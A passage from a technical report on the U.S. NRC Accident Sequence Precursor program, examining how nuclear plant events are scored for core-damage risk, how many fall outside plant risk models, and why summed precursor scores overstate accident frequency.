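One of the 109 precursors occurred at the second reactor of the Zion plant in Illinois. Zion 2 had three auxiliary feedwater pumps, two driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine, to carry heat away from the reactor when the main feedwater stopped. During a monthly test on 9 April 1982, both electric pumps started, but the valves that should have sent cooling water to their oil coolers stayed shut. Silt from the plant's service water had built up over the years and jammed them, though one opened when somebody tapped it.

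The analysts treated both electric pumps as out of action, even though the pumps had started. Nobody knew when the valves had jammed, so the analysts assumed they had been jammed for half of the 30 days between tests, or 360 hours.

In the normal model, the first electric pump fails with probability 0.02, the second fails with probability 0.1 if the first has failed, and the turbine pump fails with probability 0.05. The 0.1 includes the allowance for a shared cause. Components that all three pumps depend on add 0.00028. The chance of losing the whole system is therefore 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.00028, or 0.00038. Setting the failure probabilities of both electric pumps to 1 raises it to about 0.05, more than a hundred times the normal value.

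The largest contribution to the score came from a path that begins with an ordinary reactor shutdown:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one shutdown within 360 hours | 0.42 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails | 0.05 |
| The crew does not restore it | 0.45 |
| Main feedwater fails | 0.2 |
| The crew does not restore it | 0.34 |
| Last-resort cooling fails | 0.03 |
| All of these (core damage) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

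The 0.42 is the chance of at least one shutdown in 360 hours, given a rate of 0.0015 per hour, or 0.54 shutdowns on average. The analysts used this chance rather than the average because the first shutdown would have exposed the jammed valves. Last-resort cooling, or "feed and bleed", means pumping water straight into the reactor and letting it escape through relief valves. The 0.45 is the model's standard value, which the analysts kept even though a tap had freed one valve.

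A further 12 in a million came from shutdowns in which the control rods fail to drop into the core. The analysts assumed that auxiliary feedwater could not handle that case without the electric pumps. Smaller paths, including a loss of grid power, added about three in a million. The total ΔCDP was 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 34 in a million. The normal chance of core damage over the same 360 hours was 1.9 in a million, so the silt multiplied it almost twentyfold.

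The score is sensitive to two judgments. If the valves had jammed right after the previous test, it would have been about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. It would have been similar to that if the silt had doubled the turbine pump's chance of failure. The analysts left that chance at its normal value because the pump was operable.

A third judgment, which matters more for completeness, was to keep the failure probabilities of Zion's emergency diesel generators at their normal values, even though service water also cooled the diesels. The analysts had no report of silt in the diesels' cooling. Still, silt can affect more than one system, and the model allowed for common-cause failures only within each system. If the silt had also threatened the diesels, the true score would have included paths in which the plant lost grid power and had few pumps and no diesels working, and the calculation gave those paths no extra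 weight.

The event fitted the model easily only because the model treated each pump as a single unit, so it needed no entry for silt or even for the valves. That is good enough for measuring how close Zion 2 came to core damage through the loss of its feedwater, but the easy fit is not evidence that the modelers had foreseen the silt.

### What a score can reveal about missing sequences

The faulty switchboard from the first section, which is in neither of the small plant's trees, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it cuts the pumps off from both working diesels during a loss of grid power, and the grid returns just in time.

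An analyst who enters only the failures the model includes would record a loss of grid power with no failed diesels. The score would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, the same as for an uneventful loss of power. A second analyst, who realizes that the pumps had no power from the diesels, would mark the top event for diesel power as failed and get a score of 0.1, more than 500 times higher. If a test had revealed the fault after 30 days with the grid intact, the first analyst would have scored it zero and the second 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

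Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Their results differ only because of the comparison step, and noticing this takes an engineer who understands the wiring. Even the higher score covers only the ways the model lists for the accident to continue from there. A high score is good evidence that a plant came close to damage along a path in the model, but a low score can mean either that the plant was well protected or that the model omits the path, and the score doesn't help distinguish the two.

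Anyone using the program to test completeness should therefore study both the changes that analysts had to make before they could score an event and the events they never scored. Sattison counts 53 potentially significant events in 1990 that analysts found impractical to analyze or lacked enough information about, compared with 28 precursors. The number of these unanalyzed events fell to 19 by 1993 and to zero by 1997. Better models probably account for some of that fall, but the criteria for selecting events also changed over those years.

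Most of these events were probably not sequences missing from the risk models. Forester and colleagues explain that their 46 events usually involved equipment that had deteriorated to an unknown extent. Assuming that it had failed completely for a year would have produced alarming scores that the facts did not support. But the category also included events that analysts could not reasonably represent in a PRA. A separate appendix describes 15 "interesting" events, which involved unusual equipment failure modes but did not qualify as precursors. None of these 61 events appears in the ranked list of scores.

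## Events that the models did not contain

Between 1997 and 2005, NRC staff reviewed the precursors several times and counted those that existing risk studies had missed. In March 2002, Travers told the Commissioners that 19 percent of the precursors from 1994 to 2000 involved an initiating event or an equipment condition that PRAs did not typically include. The comparison also covered the individual plant examinations, risk studies that plant owners had carried out at the agency's request.

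Analysts can still score an event that the models don't contain by adding what is missing. They build a special model for the occasional fire, flood, earthquake or tornado, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008). The 19 percent therefore covers only events for which analysts managed to fill the gap and the resulting probability was at least one in a million.

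### Eight events at fourteen reactors

The 19 percent comes from a list of eight events, which count as 14 of about 74 precursors because a fault shared by three reactors at one site, for example, counts as three. If each event counts once, however many reactors it affected, the yearly results add up to roughly 58 events, and the eight make up 14 percent of them. With so few events, chance alone means the underlying share could be anywhere from about 7 to 25 percent.

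The count by reactor shows how many reactors were running with a risk that their studies left out. The count by event is a better measure of how complete the studies were, since three reactors with the same wrongly calibrated instrument reveal one gap. Even the count of eight events overstates the number of different gaps, because three of them involved steam or hot water escaping from pipes in a turbine building. Treating those three as one leaves six gaps.

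Nine of the 14 reactor-level precursors came from two sites, Oconee in South Carolina and Cook in Michigan. Cook had been under heavy regulatory scrutiny since August 1997, and NRC staff had collected 117 safety issues there. Travers (1999), the second of two papers titled *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, reports that the staff had reviewed 94 of them and found one likely precursor, one of the missing steam sequences. Cook and Oconee may have been unusually flawed, but it is at least as plausible that other plants had similar faults and nobody searched them as hard.

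Three more events seem to belong on the 2002 list. Travers (1998) noted in the first *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* that three of the five precursors for 1997 involved mechanisms that the plants' studies did not explicitly consider. At Maine Yankee, trapped water could expand in the heat of an accident and lock valves shut. At Oconee, a low tank level damaged two high-pressure pumps. At St. Lucie in Florida, the setting that switches emergency cooling from one water source to another was wrong. Including these three events would raise the share by reactor from 19 to 23 percent.

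### Why the share rose to 26 percent

| Years covered | Share outside the models | Year of the status paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | About 15% | 1998, repeating a 1997 result |
| 1994–1997 | About 15% | 1999 |
| 1994–2000 | 19% | 2002 |
| 1993–2004 | About 26% | 2005 |

The last figure comes from *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005), which lists, in 23 entries, the 43 of 163 precursors that lay outside the models. The share rose from 16 percent (14 of 89) before October 2000, the start of the 2001 fiscal year, to 39 percent (29 of 74) in the next four years.

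The change came from the program's wider scope, not from a sudden decline in the models. Around 2000 the program began considering every kind of degraded condition, including possible fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and breaks in high-energy pipes, many of which it had previously screened out. It also began including all inspection findings above Green. Reyes counts 23 precursors that the older rules would have excluded.

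*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1994* (Belles, Cletcher and colleagues, 1995), the program's report on that year, contains those older rules. Reviewers could drop an event if it was only a design error discovered by reanalysis, or a structural degradation. They did not drop every design error, and one at the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut became a precursor in 1996. By 2008 the exemption for design errors covered only small ones. Design errors and degraded structures make up a good part of the later list of unmodeled events, so the program had been setting aside the kinds of event most likely to show a gap in the models.

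Two other changes make the jump look larger than it was. The 2002 list covered events not *typically* modeled, while the 2005 list used a looser criterion, events not *explicitly* modeled in the study of the plant concerned. Ten of the 29 later precursors were also cracked nozzles in reactor vessel heads, the same mechanism at ten reactors, and analysts had not finished scoring them. Without the nozzles, the share after October 2000 is 19 of 64, or 30 percent, which is still nearly twice the earlier share.

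The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not report the count every year. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP)* (Travers, 2003) gave no such share among the year's results, and by 2013 the commission had dropped the count. It instead compared the year's events with the engineering societies' standard for PRAs and found that none showed the standard to be inadequate. That test is much easier to pass, because a standard can cover electrical faults in general while a particular plant's fault trees omit the one that matters.

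In January 2012, a break in one of the three phases of the outside power supply at the Byron plant in Illinois left the second reactor's safety equipment without usable power. The operators took eight minutes to diagnose the problem and connect the diesel generators. The event scored one in 10,000. The earlier tally would have required someone to check whether Byron's own PRA included a supply with one phase missing, but the comparison with the standard did not require this.

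### The drain-down at Wolf Creek

The highest-scoring entry on the 2002 list is the 1994 loss of coolant at Wolf Creek, with a CCDP of 3 × 10⁻³. At four in the morning on 17 September, the reactor was shut down for refueling, with its coolant still at 300°F. One of two heat-removal trains was cooling it. To prepare the other train, a worker had to open a valve by hand. An electrician three feet away was working on a second valve and had asked the control room to close and reopen it for a test. Neither man realized that with both valves open, the running pump would send reactor coolant into the refueling water storage tank. The crew identified the path and closed one of the valves after 66 seconds.

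Belles and colleagues explain that in another two minutes, the coolant would have fallen to the level of the reactor's main pipes. Steam could then have filled the line through which the emergency pumps draw water from the tank, so the leak would have disabled the pumps meant to replace the lost water. The core could have started to emerge from the water within half an hour.

To calculate the score, the analysts needed the probability that a crew would fail to stop the leak within three minutes. They took a standard curve of human response times, set its midpoint at about 60 seconds because this crew had taken roughly that long, and read off 0.06. If core damage required that failure, the final score of 0.003 implies that a crew that missed the three-minute limit would also fail to save the core about one time in 20. The score, one of the highest of the 1990s, therefore depends heavily on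 one observed response time and on the analysts' judgment of what tired people could do in the next half hour.

PRAs of the time included loss-of-coolant accidents, but they mostly assumed a reactor at power with its emergency pumps ready to start. At Wolf Creek the crew had deliberately disconnected the safety injection pumps to avoid overpressurizing a cool reactor. The models left out this operating state, so they also left out the human action that began the event, since nobody lines up those two valves while a reactor is running. The gap closed slowly, and by 2005 the NRC had 72 models of plants at power but only 11 of plants at low power or shut down.

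### Ice in the water intake

The second entry is also from Wolf Creek. In 1996, frazil ice, the slush of crystals that forms in very cold moving water, built up on the screens that filter the plant's cooling water. The reactor shut down, and the plant lost one train of emergency service water, which cools its safety equipment. The steam-driven feedwater pump was also unavailable.

A plant study would normally include a reactor shutdown, the loss of a service water train and the failure of that pump. It lacked an initiating event in which cold weather both causes the shutdown and blocks the cooling water. Leaving out such an event can make the estimated frequency far too low. In an invented example, a reactor shuts down unexpectedly once a year and a service water train is out of action on one day in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 1,000 years. But if severe icing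 strikes once in 20 years and causes both problems half the time, they coincide about once in 40 years. The first estimate would then be too low by a factor of 25, even if every number used in it were correct.

The NRC's own models were even less able to represent ice blocking a service water system. The versions in daily use did not include support systems such as service water, and Travers reported in December 1999 that the agency was still testing the first versions that did.

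### Sealant in the tunnel at LaSalle

In 1996, concrete sealant injected into the service water tunnel at the LaSalle plant in Illinois fouled the cooling water systems of both reactors. The models included failures of pumps and coolers, and allowed for shared causes within a group of similar components. They did not connect a repair to a tunnel wall with the loss of cooling in different systems at two reactors. This is a hidden dependency, in which the model includes all the components but omits what makes them fail together.

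The silt at Zion was also foreign material in service water, but it fitted its model easily because it disabled two pumps that the model already treated as a pair. At LaSalle, the material spread between parts of the plant that the models treated as separate. Sealant was found again in 2001, in the steam-driven feedwater pump of the first reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. That precursor is not on the 2005 list of unmodeled events, presumably because it disabled only one pump, which every model includes. The lists seem to record links missing from the models more reliably than unfamiliar causes.

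### Steam lines at Cook and Oconee

The last of the four cases involved no accident. In 1998 and 1999, engineers found that if a high-energy pipe broke in the turbine building at Cook or Oconee, the escaping steam could reach equipment that the plant needed to respond to the break. At Cook, the steam could disable every component cooling water pump, and a later review found several more places where a break would damage safety equipment. At Oconee, the steam could disable the 4,000-volt switchgear that feeds the safety systems.

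Even the precursor program's first, very crude set of event trees included a steam-line break as an initiating event. The models also included cooling pumps and switchgear, each with its own probability of failure, but they left out the layout of the building. A fault tree records which component supplies which, so two machines that share only the air between them appear independent in it.

The increase in core damage probability at each Oconee reactor was between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶. For the 1999 findings at Cook, the increase was 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ at each reactor. The fault at Cook had existed since construction, but the program counts at most one year of a fault's duration, so the score does not reflect the full two decades in which a pipe could have broken while the fault was present.

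### What kind of gap is most common?

The NRC did not sort its eight entries by kind. Sorting them by the piece that a modeler would have had to add gives this result:

| Event | Reactors | What the models lacked | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek drain-down, 1994 | 1 | A hot, shut-down reactor with its emergency pumps disconnected | Operating state |
| Wolf Creek ice, 1996 | 1 | Weather that causes a shutdown and blocks cooling water | Initiating event |
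| LaSalle sealant, 1996 | 2 | Material from a repair reaching several systems | Hidden dependency |
| Haddam Neck pumps, 1996 | 1 | Too little pressure at the pump inlets after a large or medium pipe break | Hidden dependency |
| Oconee tank instruments, 1998 | 3 | An emergency procedure whose conditions could never be met | Human action |
| Cook 2 steam, 1998 | 1 | Steam reaching all the component cooling pumps | Hidden dependency |
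| Oconee steam, 1999 | 3 | Steam reaching the safety switchgear | Hidden dependency |
| Cook 1 and 2 steam, 1999 | 2 | Steam reaching several kinds of safety equipment | Hidden dependency |

Some entries could go under more than one heading. The drain-down began with a human action, and the LaSalle repair could count as one too. But five of the eight entries, covering nine of the 14 reactors, fit best under hidden dependencies.

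After a loss of coolant at Oconee, operators must switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to the sump that collects spilled water. Their written procedure told them to do so when the instruments showed certain levels, but because of calibration errors, the instruments would never have shown those levels. PRAs include the possibility that operators fail to make the switch. However, they usually assume that an operator who follows the procedure will succeed, and at Oconee the operators could have succeeded only by departing from it.

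The later entries follow the same pattern. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, valves that protect the auxiliary feedwater pumps would close if the plant lost its compressed air, and running with no outlet for their water could then destroy the pumps. The relief valves needed for last-resort "feed and bleed" cooling depended on the same air. One failure could therefore disable both the ordinary way of cooling the reactor and the backup. At Palo Verde in Arizona, air pockets in the pipes threatened the flow from the sump at all three reactors.

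### Most of the risk

Reyes advised the Commissioners that an unmodeled precursor "does not imply that explicit modeling is needed", though it might offer lessons for later revisions. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model cannot list every object that might fall into a pipe, and a general failure probability may already cover the effect. If the missing events were mostly minor, leaving them out would do little harm.

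Precursors that the plants' studies did not explicitly include were about a quarter of the 163 precursors but carried roughly 70 percent of the risk. This estimate uses the same paper's breakdown of the risk, which counts a lasting fault again in each year it lasted. The feedwater fault at Point Beach and the steam fault at Cook, both on the list of unmodeled events, account for 47 percent of the total. The period's three significant precursors account for another 27 percent. Two of them, the Wolf Creek drain-down and the degraded vessel head at Davis-Besse, are also on the list, and judging by their scores, they make up about four-fifths of that 27 percent.

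The counting method raises that figure because faults at Point Beach and Cook that dated from construction were counted many times. However, unmodeled faults may last longer than others because no one tests for them, in which case the repeated counting reflects a real difference. The scores are also uncertain, and this analysis relies on them more than that uncertainty easily allows. Even so, the Lewis group's definition, which treats an omission as significant if it doubles the total risk, shows that the gaps' contribution to risk matters as well as their number. On these figures, the gaps meet that test for precursors, but this does not mean they would meet it for a plant's whole risk.

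### Events that nobody scored

The tally also leaves out the potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to analyze. Sattison gives the numbers for every year from 1988 to 1997:

| Year | Precursors | Impractical to analyze | Impractical as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 | 47% |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 | 47% |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 | 65% |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 | 61% |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 | 65% |
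| 1993 | 16 | 19 | 54% |
| 1994 | 9 | 12 | 57% |
| 1995 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1996 | 14 | 2 | 13% |
| 1997 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

In the early 1990s, the program set aside about two serious-looking events for each one it scored, but by 1997 it set aside none. The models did improve during this period. The analyses for 1994 were the first to use fault trees specific to each plant, although whole classes of plants still shared the same event trees. The encouraging explanation for the drop is that the models improved until they could represent everything.

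The dates do not fit that explanation well. The largest fall, from 51 to 19, came between 1992 and 1993, and the analysts used the same generation of models in both years. Precursors also fell by about 40 percent that year, so fewer events of either kind were passing the screening. The new models arrived for 1994, yet more than half of that year's serious events still went unanalyzed. The category then almost vanished in 1995, without a new generation of models to explain the drop.

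The missing events did not reappear elsewhere, either. If better models had made them possible to score, some should have turned up as precursors, but the number of precursors rose only from nine to ten. Some might have moved to the program's list of "interesting" events, but that list shrank from nine to six. Analysts could have scored the others and found their risk too low to count as precursors. That would be a real success for the models, but it would require a whole category of events to have turned out harmless within a year.

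Changes to the written selection criteria do not explain the timing either. Sattison describes only one change in 1993, which added events that had prompted a special inspection, and none from then until 1997. Staff could have changed how they applied the criteria without announcing it. Belles and colleagues called an event impractical if they lacked information or could not reasonably model it, given the usual level of detail in PRAs "and the resources available to the ASP Program". The number of impractical events could therefore fall because the program's resources changed, even if the reactors and models did not. On balance, the series seems to reflect what staff selected and wrote up more than how complete the models had become, though the new fault trees and fuller information from the plants must have helped.

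The unscored events could have changed the tally considerably. In 1994, staff picked out 58 potentially significant events, rejected 23 after detailed review, and set aside 12 as impractical to score. One of that year's nine precursors, the Wolf Creek drain-down, was outside the models. Most of the 12 unscored events probably involved damage of unknown extent to equipment already in the models. But if even three of them had been outside the models, the unmodeled share for that year would have been four in 12 instead of one in nine.

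### No new failure modes in 74 precursors

By contrast, Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found no new component failure modes or mechanisms among the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Hunter also reports that this was the fewest precursors in any ten-year period since the program began.

This statement does not resolve the question behind the 19 percent, because a failure mode can be familiar to the industry and still be absent from a plant's PRA, as shutdown accidents were in 1994. The statement is also about components, while the most common gap in the older list was a missing link between components already in the models. For example, a pump that stops because steam has reached its motor has failed in an ordinary way. A program could therefore find no new types of component failure for ten years and still keep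 finding hidden dependencies.

Suppose, however, that somebody repeated the old exercise and found that all 74 precursors fitted the models. What would that prove? If a share p of all precursors lay outside the models, the chance of seeing none in 74 would be (1 − p)⁷⁴. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁷⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.04

A true share above about 4 percent would have produced at least one unmodeled precursor among the 74 with a probability of 95 percent or more. This threshold is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Even 4 percent would be far below the 19 or 26 percent of earlier years, and luck could not explain the difference, because if the share were still 19 percent, the chance of 74 precursors in a row without an unmodeled one would be about one in six million.

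The 4 percent limit requires 74 independent cases, a condition the program does not meet because it counts by reactor. In 2024, for example, it counted a single diesel fault at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania twice, once for each of the plant's two reactors. If the 74 cases came from 60 separate events, the limit would be 5 percent.

Biased screening weakens the limit more. If reviewers forward 90 percent of modeled events and 30 percent of unmodeled ones, the invented rates used earlier, a limit of 4 percent on the unmodeled share of precursors becomes a limit of about 11 percent on the unmodeled share of all events before screening. If reviewers forwarded almost no unmodeled events, a record with no unmodeled events would place no useful limit on their share, however many precursors it contained.

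The limit also applies to the number of events, and risk is spread very unevenly among them. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 percent of the decade's total risk. Four percent of the precursors would be three events, which could account for most of the risk.

### Estimating the kinds of event not yet seen

The calculation above sorts events into two groups, those that fit the models and those that do not. Another approach ignores the models and asks how often the record itself produces something new. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this sort, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. If N events include n₁ kinds that have occurred exactly once, then:

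Chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

The reasoning is to remove one event from the record and treat it as the next to arrive. It will look new only if it was the only one of its kind. The fraction of events for which this is true is n₁ / N.

Suppose a record of 20 precursors contains eight diesel failures, five losses of grid power, three stuck relief valves, two failures of a high-pressure pump, one case of ice and one of sealant. Two kinds have occurred only once, so the chance that the next precursor is of a new kind is about 2/20, or 10 percent. This estimate is especially useful for events that no one has thought of, because it can be made without knowing what the new kind might be.

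The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how the analyst sorts events into kinds. An analyst might reasonably group the ice and the sealant together as "blocked cooling water". That would leave no kind that had occurred only once, and the estimate would fall from 10 percent to zero. Another analyst might separate the eight diesel failures by cause and push the estimate well above 10 percent. Species give an ecologist fairly firm categories, but the modeler chooses how finely to divide accident sequences. The estimate also gives only the chance that the next event will be new, not how dangerous it would be.

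The formula can be tested on the actual record. Of the eight entries in the 2002 list, the three steam-line cases are of one kind, and each of the other five is the only one of its kind. Five in about 58 events gives a 9 percent chance that the next precursor would involve a new kind of gap. Between October 2000 and September 2004 there were about 50 separate precursor events, counting the 2003 Northeast blackout as one. The 2005 list shows that roughly a dozen of them involved kinds of gap that were not on the 2002 list, such as cracked nozzles, air in pipes, shared compressed air, and a deteriorating bladder in a water tank. That is nearly a quarter of the events, more than twice the estimate. Some of the excess comes from the looser definition of an unmodeled event in 2005. The formula assumes that new events reach the analysts by the same route as the old ones, so much of the rest probably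 comes from the wider search that began around 2000.

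## Adding up precursors to test the predicted accident frequency

Precursors can also test the total accident frequency that a risk model predicts. If each precursor's score measures how close a plant came to core damage, analysts can add up the scores over many reactor-years and compare the result with the prediction. The program first did this in 1982, and its total was so far above the *Reactor Safety Study*'s that the nuclear industry's institute published a rival set of scores within months.

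In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) identified 169 precursors and called 52 of them significant. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. With about 70 American reactors then running, that rate implied one such accident every three to eight years. The estimate was 34 to 90 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

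The method takes one line. If pᵢ is the score of the i-th event and T is the number of reactor-years observed, then:

Accident frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

The scores of the 52 significant precursors add up to 1.94. Dividing this by the 432 reactor-years of operation gives 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, the upper end of the range. The lower end is roughly corrected for failures counted more than once in the sum.

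### Three events and 85 percent of the total

Three events accounted for most of the sum. Three Mile Island scored 1 because the core was actually damaged. The 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry scored 0.39, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.25. The remaining 49 events together contributed about 0.30.

The Rancho Seco plant lost its non-nuclear instrumentation, the gauges and controls for equipment outside the reactor. The fault kept auxiliary feedwater from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry.

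The Browns Ferry fire burned in the room where the plant's control cables came together. The operator shut down the first reactor half an hour after the fire began, and the reactor then lost power to much of its cooling equipment and steam to its feedwater pumps. The crew opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for ordinary low-pressure pumps to deliver water. At about 6 p.m. the valves lost their air supply and closed. The pressure rose, and for nearly four hours the only pump still adding water was a small one that normally serves the control rods.

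The NRC did not adopt the estimate. In a *Board Notification* to the panels hearing license applications, Purple (1982) called it a contractor's assessment of past conditions. He added that changes the agency had required after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and two similar instrument failures should remove about 85 percent of the risk. The three largest events also make up 85 percent of the sum, so his figure probably assumes that the changes had made all three kinds of accident impossible.

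### The industry's scores

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after Three Mile Island, rescored most of the events. This report relies mainly on *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, by Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), for its account of INPO's review. Like INPO, they had an interest in the outcome, because they worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka.

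INPO scored the Browns Ferry fire at no more than 0.0036, about a hundredth of the original value. Most of the gap comes from three judgments about what the crew could still have done:

| Judgment | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply fails (a) | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Crew cannot lower the pressure (b) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure pumps fail (c) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Combined: a × [b + (1 − b) × c] | 0.325 | 0.0035 |

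Basin and colleagues thought the first score of 1.0 was too harsh. The control rod pump was delivering about 100 gallons a minute, and 218 gallons a minute would have been enough to keep the core covered from 40 minutes after shutdown. Opening a single valve would have raised the flow to about 225. But the crew never opened that valve, and INPO's score of 0.05 is based on the assumption that a crew working through a fire would almost always have found this or some other way to supply water. Under the NRC's present rules on credit for backups, the score would probably fall between 0.05 and 1.0.

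For Rancho Seco, the two scores differ by a factor of about 700. William Cottrell, who directed the work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, responded to INPO at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's outside panel of experts. According to the minutes (ACRS 1983), he attributed the disagreement to engineering judgment about repairs. Where his team had assumed that a crew could not recover a failed system in time, INPO had assumed a probability of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01 that the crew would fail to do so.

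Leaving out Three Mile Island, Minarick and Kukielka's original scores add up to 0.94, or about 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. INPO's scores add up to no more than about 0.03, or 7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which is close to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s prediction. A third of INPO's total comes from one event that it scored higher than Minarick and Kukielka had. The same events can therefore contradict or support the risk study, depending on how much the analyst trusts the operators.

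The critics' estimates did not fully support the *Reactor Safety Study*. It put the probability that auxiliary feedwater would fail when needed at 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, while Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.1 × 10⁻³ and INPO 2.15 × 10⁻⁴. Even INPO's figure was nearly six times the study's, although within its error band. More than half of the failures behind Minarick and Kukielka's estimate happened at Westinghouse plants whose auxiliary feedwater systems the NRC had rated as rather reliable.

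### How much can one accident show?

Three Mile Island alone gives a frequency of 1 / 432, or 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, but a single event is weak evidence. If accidents occur at random, one in 432 reactor-years is compatible, at 90 percent confidence, with any frequency from about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻². Cottrell made the same point in his preface to the 1982 report, wondering whether such an accident was due every four years or every hundred. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

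The *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure lies just outside that interval. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 432 reactor-years would have been about 2 percent. But the precursor study exists partly because of the accident, and the period it covers ended in the year of the accident. Choosing a period that ends just after an accident inflates the rate. Roughly 100 American reactors have since run for about 45 years without another core melt. One accident in all those years, including the original 432 reactor-years, gives a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

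An NRC staff member told the advisory committee that giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1 biased the total. He wanted to score it like every other precursor, by estimating how likely core damage had been given the early failures. This would be more consistent, but it would remove the only undisputed outcome from the total and make it depend entirely on analysts' judgment.

Basin and colleagues wrote that comparing the precursor total with a PRA "has no real meaning of itself". The total averages over an industry's past, whereas a PRA describes one plant. They have a point about any particular plant, but an average over many plants should still roughly match the average of their PRAs. A better objection is that the two sides counted different events. The precursor analysts counted an accident whenever the required cooling systems failed, even though a core can survive that. The *Reactor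 Safety Study* estimated the frequency of core melts, which must be rarer.

Other errors lowered the total. Minarick's team reread a tenth of the event reports and found four precursors they had missed, which suggests that 35 to 40 were missing overall. The study also gave a low score to the 1977 event at Davis-Besse that resembled Three Mile Island. Minarick explained that the plant's report included too little detail about how the operators had cut back the emergency cooling.

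### Why the sum comes out too high

Even with perfect reports and perfect judgment, the method overestimates. Suppose a disturbance occurs 0.1 times a year at a plant with two cooling trains. Each train fails independently one time in 100, and the core is damaged only if both fail. The true frequency is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per year

Now let an analyst score every disturbance by the program's convention, in which a failed train gets a failure probability of 1 and a train that worked keeps its usual 0.01:

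| What happened | How often | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains worked | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 |
| One failed | 0.0198 | 0.01 | 0.000198 |
| Both failed | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.000100 |
| Average score | | | 0.000396 |

With 0.1 disturbances a year, the expected sum is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or four times the true accident frequency. Only the last row consists of accidents, and it equals the true frequency by itself. The other two rows add risk from events that ended safely.

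The underlying mistake is to count each failure twice. A failed train enters the sum as an observed failure, with the value 1. It also enters through the 0.01, which analysts derived from past failures and apply to every occasion when the train worked. This double counting roughly doubles the result for each train, so the result is about four times too high with two trains and would be about eight times too high with three.

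The program leaves out routine disturbances, which removes the first row and lowers the sum to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Adding degraded conditions raises it again. If each train's failures are really outages that disable it 1 percent of the time, and tests eventually reveal them all, their scores add another 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. This counts the same accident sequence again, because the analyst scores a disturbance by what might have failed after it and an outage by what disturbance might have occurred during it. If every outage and every disturbance is scored, including the routine ones, the total is 7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or seven times the true frequency.

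The program's analysts understood the problem early. Minarick told the advisory committee that the 4.5 × 10⁻³ might be three times too high. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1980–1981*, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) calculated an overcounting factor of between one and two for each safety function in the event tree. The factor is near two when equipment fails as often in real emergencies as in tests. It falls toward one when real disturbances cause many more failures than tests would suggest, because the test-based average is then too small to add much.

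Double counting cannot explain the whole gap between the 1982 total and the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. Correcting by a factor of three, or even seven, is much smaller than a factor of 90, and the correction does not apply to an accident that actually happened.

### The total for 1980 and 1981

For the next two years, the estimate fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Cottrell and colleagues recalculated the earlier period the same way and got 2.3 × 10⁻³, about 14 times higher. They advised readers to treat the difference only as a sign that the frequency was falling. The rate of precursors had hardly changed, but the later ones scored lower.

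The fall came partly from the plants and partly from the scoring. In February 1980, the Crystal River plant in Florida lost power to its non-nuclear instruments, an event that NRC reviewers likened to Rancho Seco. It scored 0.005, a fiftieth of Rancho Seco's 0.25. One reason is that the analysts gave no credit for last-resort "feed and bleed" cooling for events before Three Mile Island but gave some for later ones. The change was fair because operators had learned to use this cooling by then, but it lowered the score of every later event of this kind.

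To limit double counting, the team added up only the 30 precursors that involved an initiating event. This excluded the highest-scoring precursor of the two years (0.0067), the loss of the heat exchangers that remove leftover heat at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. Excluding such events is reasonable for the arithmetic because the estimated failure probabilities already reflect them. But it makes the total depend on even fewer cases, and two of the 30 made up nearly 60 percent of the scored risk.

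The 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ also includes 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for events that nobody reported, because plants did not have to report ordinary losses of feedwater. The analysts took this part from their own event trees, so about a fifth of the figure used to check risk models came from a risk model.

### Statistical repairs

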